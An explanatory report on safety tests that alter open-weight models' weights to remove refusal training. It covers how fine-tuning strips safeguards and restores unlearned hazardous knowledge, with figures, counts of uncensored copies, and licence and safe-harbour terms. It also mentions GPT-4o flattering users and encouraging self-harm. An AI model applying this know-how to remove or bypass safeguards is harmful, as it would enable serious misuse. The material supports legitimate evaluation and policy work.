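# Testing open-weight AI models by modifying them: authorisation, evaluation sets and reporting

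## Open weights, safety training and red teaming

Large language models are programs that read and write text, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Some developers keep the finished model on their own servers. Others publish it as a file, and anyone who has the file can change the model and weaken that training. Some safety evaluators therefore run modification tests, in which they change a published model and then judge the changed copy, to find out what the model would do for someone who wanted its safeguards gone. Because the tester has to build the very thing the safeguards exist to prevent, these tests raise questions of permission, law and publication that ordinary chatbot testing does not.

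### What the weights are and what training does to them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in a text, split into words and fragments of words (tokens), and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of 31 May 2026 carried by WXXI News, compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. One Qwen3 model, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in July 2025, has 235 billion weights, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

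During pretraining, the developer runs the program over trillions of tokens of text and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the true tokens more probable. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge later.

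A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it gets and does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Safety training teaches it to refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes one widely used method. People compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the first model over many rounds to become more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A shorter method adjusts the first model's weights directly from the comparisons. Both methods produce a safety-tuned model, which has the same list of weights with somewhat different values.

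A refusal is text the model generates like any other reply, not the result of checking a list of forbidden topics. Safety training makes some version of "I can't help with that" the most likely continuation when a request resembles those people marked as harmful. The model still answers some harmful requests, and users complain that it refuses innocent ones. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in a West Point journal on terrorism, uses the term "hedged compliance" for a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies the content anyway. A tester who looks only at the opening words will miscount these replies as refusals.

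The same article distinguishes a model's capability (its knowledge and reasoning ability) from its disposition (what it will reveal, to whom and on what pretext). Safety training mostly changes disposition and leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place. Some developers also try to limit capability by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining text, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Casper and colleagues report both successes and failures with this approach.

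Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected data. It is the same operation as pretraining, on a far smaller scale. Safety training is itself a form of fine-tuning, so anyone who holds the weights can train the model further after the developer has finished. In one political example, Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B because the model gave evasive or state-approved answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, propaganda-like answers fell from 22% to 1%, the model handled tasks as well as before, and the extra training cost very little compared with the original pretraining. The laboratory drew the sweeping conclusion that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." It was testing its own model, so the exact drop deserves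 some caution.

People can cheaply remove safeguards against harmful use from a downloadable model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests of 21 popular open-weight models, run with the non-profit research group FAR.AI. The team could weaken the safeguards of every model. Casper and colleagues claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defence can make removal harder but not impossible.

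An altered model is a copy whose weights someone has changed after release. A jailbreak leaves the weights as they were and uses a cleverly worded prompt to get a harmful answer. Writing such a prompt takes some skill, and a provider can often fix the weakness it exploits. A change to the weights lasts, and everyone who downloads the copy gets it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared 20 altered models with unaltered ones on a set of unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests, while the unaltered models, whose safety training was intact, still complied with 19.2%. The researchers generated the prompts for the study, and another set would give different figures, but the gap is large.

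### Open source and outside filters

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and change. Journalists often call any such model "open-source", but open source requires more. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites, requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Many open-weight releases include neither. Licences also vary. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open for restricted use. These differences don't affect whether a tester is able to alter a model, because that takes only the weights.

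A closed model, by contrast, stays with its developer, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. In addition to refusal training, the developer can screen requests and answers, monitor accounts for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These additional protections are not part of the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides which filters to use, if any. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable. A downloaded model does retain its refusal training, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

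In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing that model, every existing copy would still work.

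AISI points out that open-weight models also have advantages for users, who can run them privately, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not changing, since no provider can alter or retire them. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs direct access to weights.

### How capable and how common these models are

*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted over 3 billion downloads of them between November 2023 and March 2026. The best of them are not far behind the best closed models. On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025, 153.7). The uncertainty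 range for Kimi K2.6's score, 148 to 159, is wider than the 8-point gap, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison. Open models do not seem to be catching up on this measure, since an October 2025 estimate, also listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the gap at about three months.

Epoch's four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest, which would raise Epoch's figure to seven or eight months. The post also notes that private testers often use open models through outside hosting services that may deliver degraded versions, which could exaggerate the gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, relying on external data, gives a range of four to eight months, which covers both estimates.

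In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what the open models can do, and it declines to predict whether they will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A later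 open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation still found a wide gap between it and the leading US models.

The newest estimate, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the gap is widening again. A model that lags can still be harmful. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

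Altered copies are now common, though estimates of their number depend on what is counted. Most are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose content policy forbids some of them. NPR found over 6,000 altered models of one kind listed there in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 11 November 2026) gives a newer count of more than 6,500 in July. That count includes a wider set of labels, so the increase of about 500 cannot be taken as growth since May.

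Broader searches find more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had collected 8,608 repositories by October 2025 (a repository is one upload, usually holding one model), using search terms loose enough to catch some models meant for role-play. The largest census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), searched in several languages, followed known producers, and used a language model to sort the 17,727 candidates, leaving 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, only 3,471 held original altered models, while 8,164 held compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

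So the 2026 evidence suggests there are a few thousand distinct altered models, and "over 12,000" is a fair figure only for uploads. The counts are a poor guide to how many people use these models, since one person may download a model many times. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so a typical upload probably draws little interest. Not all use is malicious. NPR's interviewees mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

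### Red teaming, with and without permission

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, which in American war games of the Cold War meant the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the term for a group that an organisation engages to attack it as a real adversary would. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes authorisation in the definition. The client and the team agree beforehand which systems the team may attack, and the team reports its findings to the client. Without that agreement, the same acts would be a break-in, which is a crime in most countries.

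In AI, "red teaming" still means attacking a system, but often without the developer's agreement. Around 2022, developers such as Anthropic and DeepMind were using the term for having people or other models try to draw harmful answers from their own models. That is still red teaming in the security sense, and so is a developer's modification test of its own model, such as the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, described AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws, "often" in collaboration with developers, which also allows for testing that no developer asked for.

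One company, Alice, has done both kinds. According to NPR, it has red-teamed models for their developers, and in May 2026 it worked with the Financial Times on tests of altered versions of other companies' models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which reprints the story, reports that Alice had not notified Meta or Google before sharing its findings with the Financial Times. Google replied that the removal of safeguards was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Competitors also test altered models. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic researchers tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found that, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

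A security team needs its client's consent because it is attacking the client's machines, which hold the client's data and perhaps its customers' data. Someone who tests a downloaded model works on a private copy, on hardware they choose, and doesn't need to touch the developer's systems. The usual reason for asking permission therefore mostly doesn't apply, and the developer may learn of the test only from the published results.

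## Why testers change the weights before they judge a model

A modification test is a safety evaluation in which testers change the weights of a copy of a model, in ways that other people could, and then measure what the altered copy refuses and what it can do. Testers use the results to judge the original model. The developer runs these tests before release to find out whether the model is safe to publish, and outsiders run them after release to find out what people could turn it into.

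Testers need a threat model, which states who the assumed attacker is and what skill, money, data and time they have. A state laboratory can do more to a model than a student with one gaming computer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) says that evaluators routinely leave these assumptions unstated or vague. Zhang proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker in advance, including prior knowledge of the field and the time available, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before collecting data. Otherwise, two teams can report different dangers from the same model only because they imagined different attackers.

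### What a modification test is not

Red teamers who look for jailbreaks don't change the weights. That suits a closed model, where users mainly control the wording of the prompt.

In a plain capability test, testers give the released model a set of problems and count the right answers. If the model declines some problems, or if the developer has trained it to do badly at a subject, a copy with altered weights could score higher. A modification test often includes the same problems, but testers give them to the altered copy.

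Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, so careful users check for this after adapting a model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses the term "benign finetuning" for standard training on helpful data with no particular attention to safety. Like a modification test, this check measures safety after the weights have changed, but the changes were meant to make the model better at a job. A good result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately tried to break the safeguards.

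Someone who uncensors a model for use may make the same alteration as a tester, but they want the altered model itself, keep it running and perhaps upload it. A tester who uploads the altered copy has also uncensored a model for use, whatever they originally intended.

### The argument for changing the weights

The case for modification tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever publishes a model's weights also publishes whatever others can cheaply make from them.
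2. A test of the released version alone therefore measures a different object from the one the public receives.
3. Changing the weights brings out behaviour and skill that prompting misses.
4. So anyone deciding whether to publish the weights needs a modification test.

There is little doubt that small models can be altered cheaply, given how many altered copies people have already made. This is less clear for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that even running one of these takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

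Testers who examine an open-weight model only as released may be measuring the wrong thing. A regulator assessing a blank-firing pistol wants to know how easily a buyer could convert it to fire bullets, and firing blanks won't show that. Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models. An evaluator can fairly judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they say, the evaluator should judge the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise warns that auditors who only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess the risks from modification.

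*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called for pre-release risk assessments to cover how people could modify a model for misuse. Yet in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it by adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Prompting and weight changes compared

The most direct evidence that prompting misses some capabilities comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team started with a small Llama model from Meta, with eight billion weights, and tried to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm, a process called unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model as each method ran. Adding one model from another group gave them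 65 in all. They measured how much of the knowledge remained in each model with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology.

They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five used prompts, four changed the model's weights, and two changed the intermediate values the model computes while it runs. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from each unlearning method.

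| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Seven of the unlearning methods | 24–32% | 27–39% | 57–71% |
| The remaining method | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested only with prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. With seven of the eight methods, it was still there or could be restored with a little work. The eighth method made the knowledge harder to restore, but that isn't much of an achievement, because the resulting model could barely write. It scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original.

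The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, fine-tuning did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the people building the defences had not seen. In a repeat of the experiment on nine ready-made variants of the same Llama model, eight of them tuned to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting. It also took less computation than the best automated prompt attacks, so an attacker who has the weights has little reason to use prompts.

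The first row of the table shows the original model, from which nobody had tried to remove anything. There, prompts did slightly better than attacks on the model itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that changing the weights reveals more where training has suppressed something, but not that it always does. This narrower claim is enough for the argument, because developers train nearly every released chat model to suppress some answers.

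All 65 models descend from one small Llama model, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently. Multiple-choice questions also measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out laboratory work. As with a prompt test, finding no danger in a modification test may only mean that the testers didn't try the right thing. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives an upper bound on what a model might do. That seems too strong, because another team with better data could always get more capability out of the same weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Modification tests find more of the danger, but they can't show that a model is safe either.

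### If safeguards always come off, why test?

People can apparently remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so testers who remove a model's refusals and report only that it stopped refusing tell a regulator nothing new.

The sceptic is right that the refusals will not survive, but the effort it took to remove them, which durability scores are meant to measure, may still be worth knowing.

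An altered model that complies with every request may still give useless answers, so testers have to examine the answers to judge its capability. In the unlearning experiment, one of the eight versions looked safest before the attacks because it had the lowest score, 24%, but it had the highest score after them, 71%.

The developer's pretraining choices also matter. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that removing harmful material from the training text can be over ten times more effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues think this works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses. Two models can therefore lose their refusals equally easily but differ greatly in how much harmful knowledge they can then provide. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards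 increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so testers can't assume that a result from a small model holds for a larger one in the same family.

OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate the worst-case risks of releasing its weights. They say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

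### Marginal risk

Another objection is that a dangerous altered model matters only if it adds to the dangers people already face. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model openly adds to the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If an attacker can get the same help from a textbook or last year's model, the new release adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

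*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat model, works out the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The results don't always support release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found low marginal risk for one kind of misuse it examined and considerable marginal risk for another.

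Comparing a new model with existing ones is useful, but the comparison needs the result of the modification test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model answers 10% of a set of dangerous questions as released and 60% once someone has altered it. The best existing open model, also altered, answers 40%. An analyst who uses the new model's released score will conclude that it adds nothing, while one who uses the altered score will find that it adds 20 percentage points. Both scores therefore have to reflect what an attacker could obtain.

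Zhang notes that the subtraction requires shared baselines, which are often hard to establish, and Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines. Relying on marginal risk alone is also a problem, because if every release adds a little risk and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, each one can pass while the total keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cautions that its framework is incomplete as a basis for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh the risks against the benefits.

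The objection does limit the argument for a full modification test to models near or beyond the best that attackers can already get. A model far weaker than those already available is unlikely to add much to what attackers can do, even after alteration, and Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for such releases.

### The hazard of the test itself

To run the test, testers have to make a dangerous copy of the model. If that copy leaks, they have modified the model for attackers, and others can pass it on without knowing how to make one.

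Removing the refusals from a model that is already public adds little risk if the copy stays on the testers' machines, since thousands of such copies are already in circulation. This argument is much weaker when the testers have trained the model to be good at biology or hacking, or when the weights are not yet public, because their copy may then be the most dangerous version in existence. Whether they should make it depends on whether they can contain it and on the risk of not testing. If a developer publishes the weights without testing, attackers may be the first to find out what the model can do, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

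Testers can also limit what they make and share. The 64 models that Che and colleagues released to other researchers were the ones from which they had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. If a test that takes fewer resources already shows that a model is too dangerous to publish, testers don't need to build a more dangerous version to confirm it.

### A hospital that loses refusals by accident

Suppose a hospital downloads a safety-tuned model and trains it further on harmless medical questions. The model gets better at medicine, but it also complies with requests it used to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on medical questions substantially degraded refusals in a Llama model with eight billion weights.

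Specialised training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 instructions that a hospital robot ought to refuse, and compared the 14 medical models among them with general-purpose counterparts. The medical models broke medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts, and several did worse. The models came from different developers, and their training may have differed in more than its medical content, so the comparison is less controlled than testing one model before and after training. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical training has made its model more or less safe, and has to test its own copy.

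An organisation that fine-tunes a model on medical questions and then tests its refusals is checking whether any were lost by accident, not simulating an attack. The results can still help the original developer, because if harmless training removes the refusals, an attacker will have little trouble removing them. But refusals that survive training on medical questions may not survive training on harmful answers. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned on harmless text, but as part of a modification test. They included it among their attacks to find out how easily suppressed knowledge would return.

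If the hospital notices the loss and decides to keep it, perhaps because the old model refused doctors' legitimate questions about overdoses, then it has uncensored a model for use. That may be defensible, but the hospital now has to control who can access the model.

### A developer who removes political censorship

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, refuses or gives official answers to many questions about Chinese politics. The American company Perplexity retrained it to answer them and published the result as *R1 1776*. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team said it could not use the model's reasoning without first reducing its bias and censorship. The model card for *R1 1776* says that human annotators and language models used a multilingual set of more than 1,000 examples to judge how often the retrained model evaded sensitive questions. Perplexity also checked that the model's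 mathematics and reasoning had not got worse.

Perplexity changed a model's weights and measured the altered copy, but it did not run a modification test, because it wanted a product and took the measurements for quality control. It also did not necessarily remove the safeguards that matter here, since a model can discuss Tiananmen Square freely and still refuse to help with a weapon.

Tests of evasiveness and mathematics cannot show whether this one still does. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) distinguish "global" censorship, meaning refusals that most models share, from "local" censorship, which reflects one developer's policies. The two are easy to confuse. In an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, they found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83%. Many of the prompts were harmful requests with a Chinese political setting. Training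 a model to answer everything in that set would therefore remove ordinary safeguards along with the censorship.

To separate censorship from safety refusals, Naseh and colleagues discarded every prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, which left about 10,030 that R1 censored. A developer could sort its training examples the same way, but would still have to test whether the retrained model refuses harmful requests, because the two kinds of refusal may not be cleanly separated inside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a thin mask over a neutral core nor a fixed essence of the model. Retrained variants kept their reasoning ability, but that is no evidence that they kept their other refusals.

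## Who can authorise a test on weights that anyone can download

DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone change the model, so Perplexity didn't need to ask before retraining it. Many other testers don't need the developer's permission either. Some still describe their work as "authorised", which may mean only that the licence allows anyone to change the weights. A reader may think the developer asked for the test, or that somebody responsible approved the plan.

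### Four meanings of "authorised"

A tester who claims authorisation may mean that the developer's licence permits the test, that the developer commissioned it, that the tester's own institution approved it, or that a state permits it. Any of these can be true without the others.

A student who alters gpt-oss at home has only the permission given in OpenAI's licence. A tester commissioned by a developer may be working on a model that has no public licence yet. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a network of outside red teamers whom OpenAI vets and commissions for particular jobs, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI's commission doesn't entitle them to test another company's model, and it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

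A university committee can approve a study that the model's licence forbids. The university then shares responsibility for the work, but it can't waive the developer's terms. A government can also tell one of its agencies to test a model without the developer's agreement. Whether that instruction overrides the licence depends on the country's law. Meta, for example, says government agencies, among others, should ask before doing something its terms prohibit.

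Calling a test "red teaming" doesn't establish whether it was authorised, because in AI the term covers tests done with or without the developer's consent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this broad sense.

### What the licences allow

Developers' terms differ most on whether users may deliberately remove safeguards.

| Model family | Changing the weights | Removing safeguards | Exemption for safety research |
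| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Allowed, with an exception for some users in the EU | Forbidden | None, but Meta considers requests |
| Gemma before version 4 (Google) | Allowed within Google's terms | Forbidden | None |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Allowed | No ban in the licence | Not needed |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Allowed | No specific ban, but users must obey the law | Not needed |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Allowed | No ban in the licence | Not needed |

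Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* gives users the right to "make modifications to the Llama Materials". But anyone who uses the model also accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The policy doesn't define safety measures, but refusal training almost certainly counts as one. So Meta allows fine-tuning in general but forbids the fine-tuning that a modification test needs.

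The word "intentionally" probably protects the hospital whose model loses its refusals by accident, at least until the hospital notices and decides to leave the model that way. Meta left the word out of the same ban in its policy for another model, Chameleon.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, academic institutions and government agencies to write in about uses that the terms prohibit, and promises to consider them "on a case-by-case basis". Meta can refuse, so this is weaker than an exemption. Meta also says it has no access to what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. It will therefore usually learn of a breach only if the tester publishes, so the ban mostly deters people who intend to be open about their work.

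Meta's terms also depend on where the tester is based. Meta grants no right to modify Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies based mainly there. According to Meta's answers to users, someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job but not for their own purposes.

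Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, resemble Meta's terms. They permit changes to the weights but incorporate the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Refusal training may not count as a safety filter, but Google also forbids users to intentionally drive the model, or anything derived from it, to act against the policy. Testers do this when they ask an altered copy for prohibited answers or try jailbreaks on the original. The only exception for scientific purposes concerns sexually explicit content.

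If a user breaks these terms, Google can end the licence, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and of anything made from it. A tester would therefore have to delete the altered model used to produce the published results. Sharing a copy with a second laboratory counts as distribution, so the tester must pass on the use restrictions and mark the changed files.

Google dropped these conditions for Gemma 4 in April 2026 and chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose if they keep certain notices and mark the files they changed. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says that researchers can now pursue their work "however they see fit". OpenAI had already used Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, with a short *USAGE POLICY* that requires users to "comply with all applicable law". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*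 (2026) reports that Meta used the same licence for Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Meta describes the uncompressed weights as being for "fine-tuning and research".

A tester has to check the licence of the exact model, because Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral have both used Apache 2.0 for some models and their own licences for others. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* noted in 2025 that many Chinese models had been released under Apache 2.0. The terms can also depend on where the tester gets the model. NVIDIA hosts Muse Glimmer and applies its own model agreement to people who use it there, although the underlying model is under Apache 2.0.

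The newer licences make modification tests easier to carry out legally, but permission under them is no evidence that a tester is responsible. Apache 2.0 gives a government laboratory and a fraudster the same rights, including the right to publish an altered copy. A tester who says "the licence allows it" has therefore explained only the developer's terms, not how they will handle the model.

### Safe harbours for research on hosted systems

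A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise research that follows stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues proposed one in March 2024 because the leading AI companies' terms prohibited much outside safety research. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

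Several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways to get into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and waives any terms that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. The technical part protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers and doesn't block research merely because it goes against the company's interests. It also sets up an access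 programme with independent and timely review, hears appeals, and restores accounts it wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers must test only the systems that the company has put in scope and report any flaw promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. They must not disrupt the service, harm its users or deliberately look at other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report the exposure and delete their copies.

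Under the legal part of the proposal, researchers don't have to prove good intentions in advance, but anyone who claims its protection must be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company should not be the sole judge of that conduct. The company's promise covers only civil claims, because a company can't excuse anyone from criminal law.

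Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard promise for its customers to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it commits to treating good-faith AI research as authorised, refraining from legal action, granting limited exemptions from its terms, and supporting researchers if third parties bring claims over the authorised work.

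HackerOne's documentation says the promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safety behaviour. An organisation that adopts it can't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. The organisation still chooses which of its systems are open to testing, and adopting the promise doesn't add any.

### What a safe harbour adds for a downloaded copy

Both schemes mainly protect people who test a system on the company's own servers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, the 2024 proposal is about proprietary models, particularly those with millions of users. How much of the protection extends to someone who tests a model on their own machine?

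The promise not to ban accounts gives the tester no extra protection, because the tester doesn't need an account to run the model. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason so many red teamers chose Llama.

The promise not to sue is more useful, but only for models whose developers ban this kind of modification, which the developers of gpt-oss and Gemma 4 do not. Removing Llama 4's refusals breaks Meta's policy and is a breach of contract, but Meta could permit it for research by waiving the policy. Longpre and colleagues point out that companies such as Meta can revoke access rights even to open models. A university would still have the file after that, but it may not want to keep working on a model it no longer has a licence for.

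HackerOne's promise is harder to apply, because it covers only AI systems "owned or controlled by the adopting organization". A developer doesn't control a copy on somebody else's computer. It may own rights in the weights, but the tester owns the machine and has made a new version of the model. It is therefore unclear whether the promise covers that version, and testers shouldn't have to rely on a favourable reading. A developer could remove the doubt by listing its downloadable models in the programme's scope and stating that testers may alter private copies. Until it does, the tester can ask for permission in writing.

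The researcher's duties also fit open-weight models poorly. Testing a private copy disturbs no other users and usually exposes no one else's data. The 90 days of silence give a company time to repair a flaw before criminals learn of it, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A delay may still be useful if the next version is close to release, or if the tester found the flaw in a model that isn't public yet.

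Neither scheme sets out how the tester should keep the altered copy from reaching other people, which is the most important duty in a modification test. The schemes had no need to, because testing a hosted chatbot produces a record of conversations, not a working model.

The schemes matter again when a tester uses somebody else's computers. Meta warns that companies hosting Llama may add their own terms, and a cloud provider could suspend a tester who runs an altered model. A safe harbour from the model's developer wouldn't prevent that, so the tester would need a similar promise from the provider.

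### Making the claim checkable

Even when the licence lets anyone do the test, a tester's authorisation matters if the tester wants something from other people, such as a restricted set of test questions, computing time, another team's altered model, or a reader's trust. Those people need a claim they can check. They can check it if the tester provides six pieces of information, which can fit on two pages.

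| What the tester provides | What somebody else can check |
| --- | --- |
| A named accountable body | A person there, reached through the body's own public contact details, confirms the test and has the power to stop it |
| A written scope | A document dated before the work began gives the model version, the kinds of change and the subjects to be tested |
| A threat model | The changes match what the assumed attacker could do with the stated skill, money, data and time |
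| A custody plan | The plan lists who can open the altered copy, where they keep it and whether they may share it |
| An end date | By that day the testers have deleted the copy or obtained a new approval |
| A reporting plan | The plan says who will receive the results, when, and what the testers will leave out |

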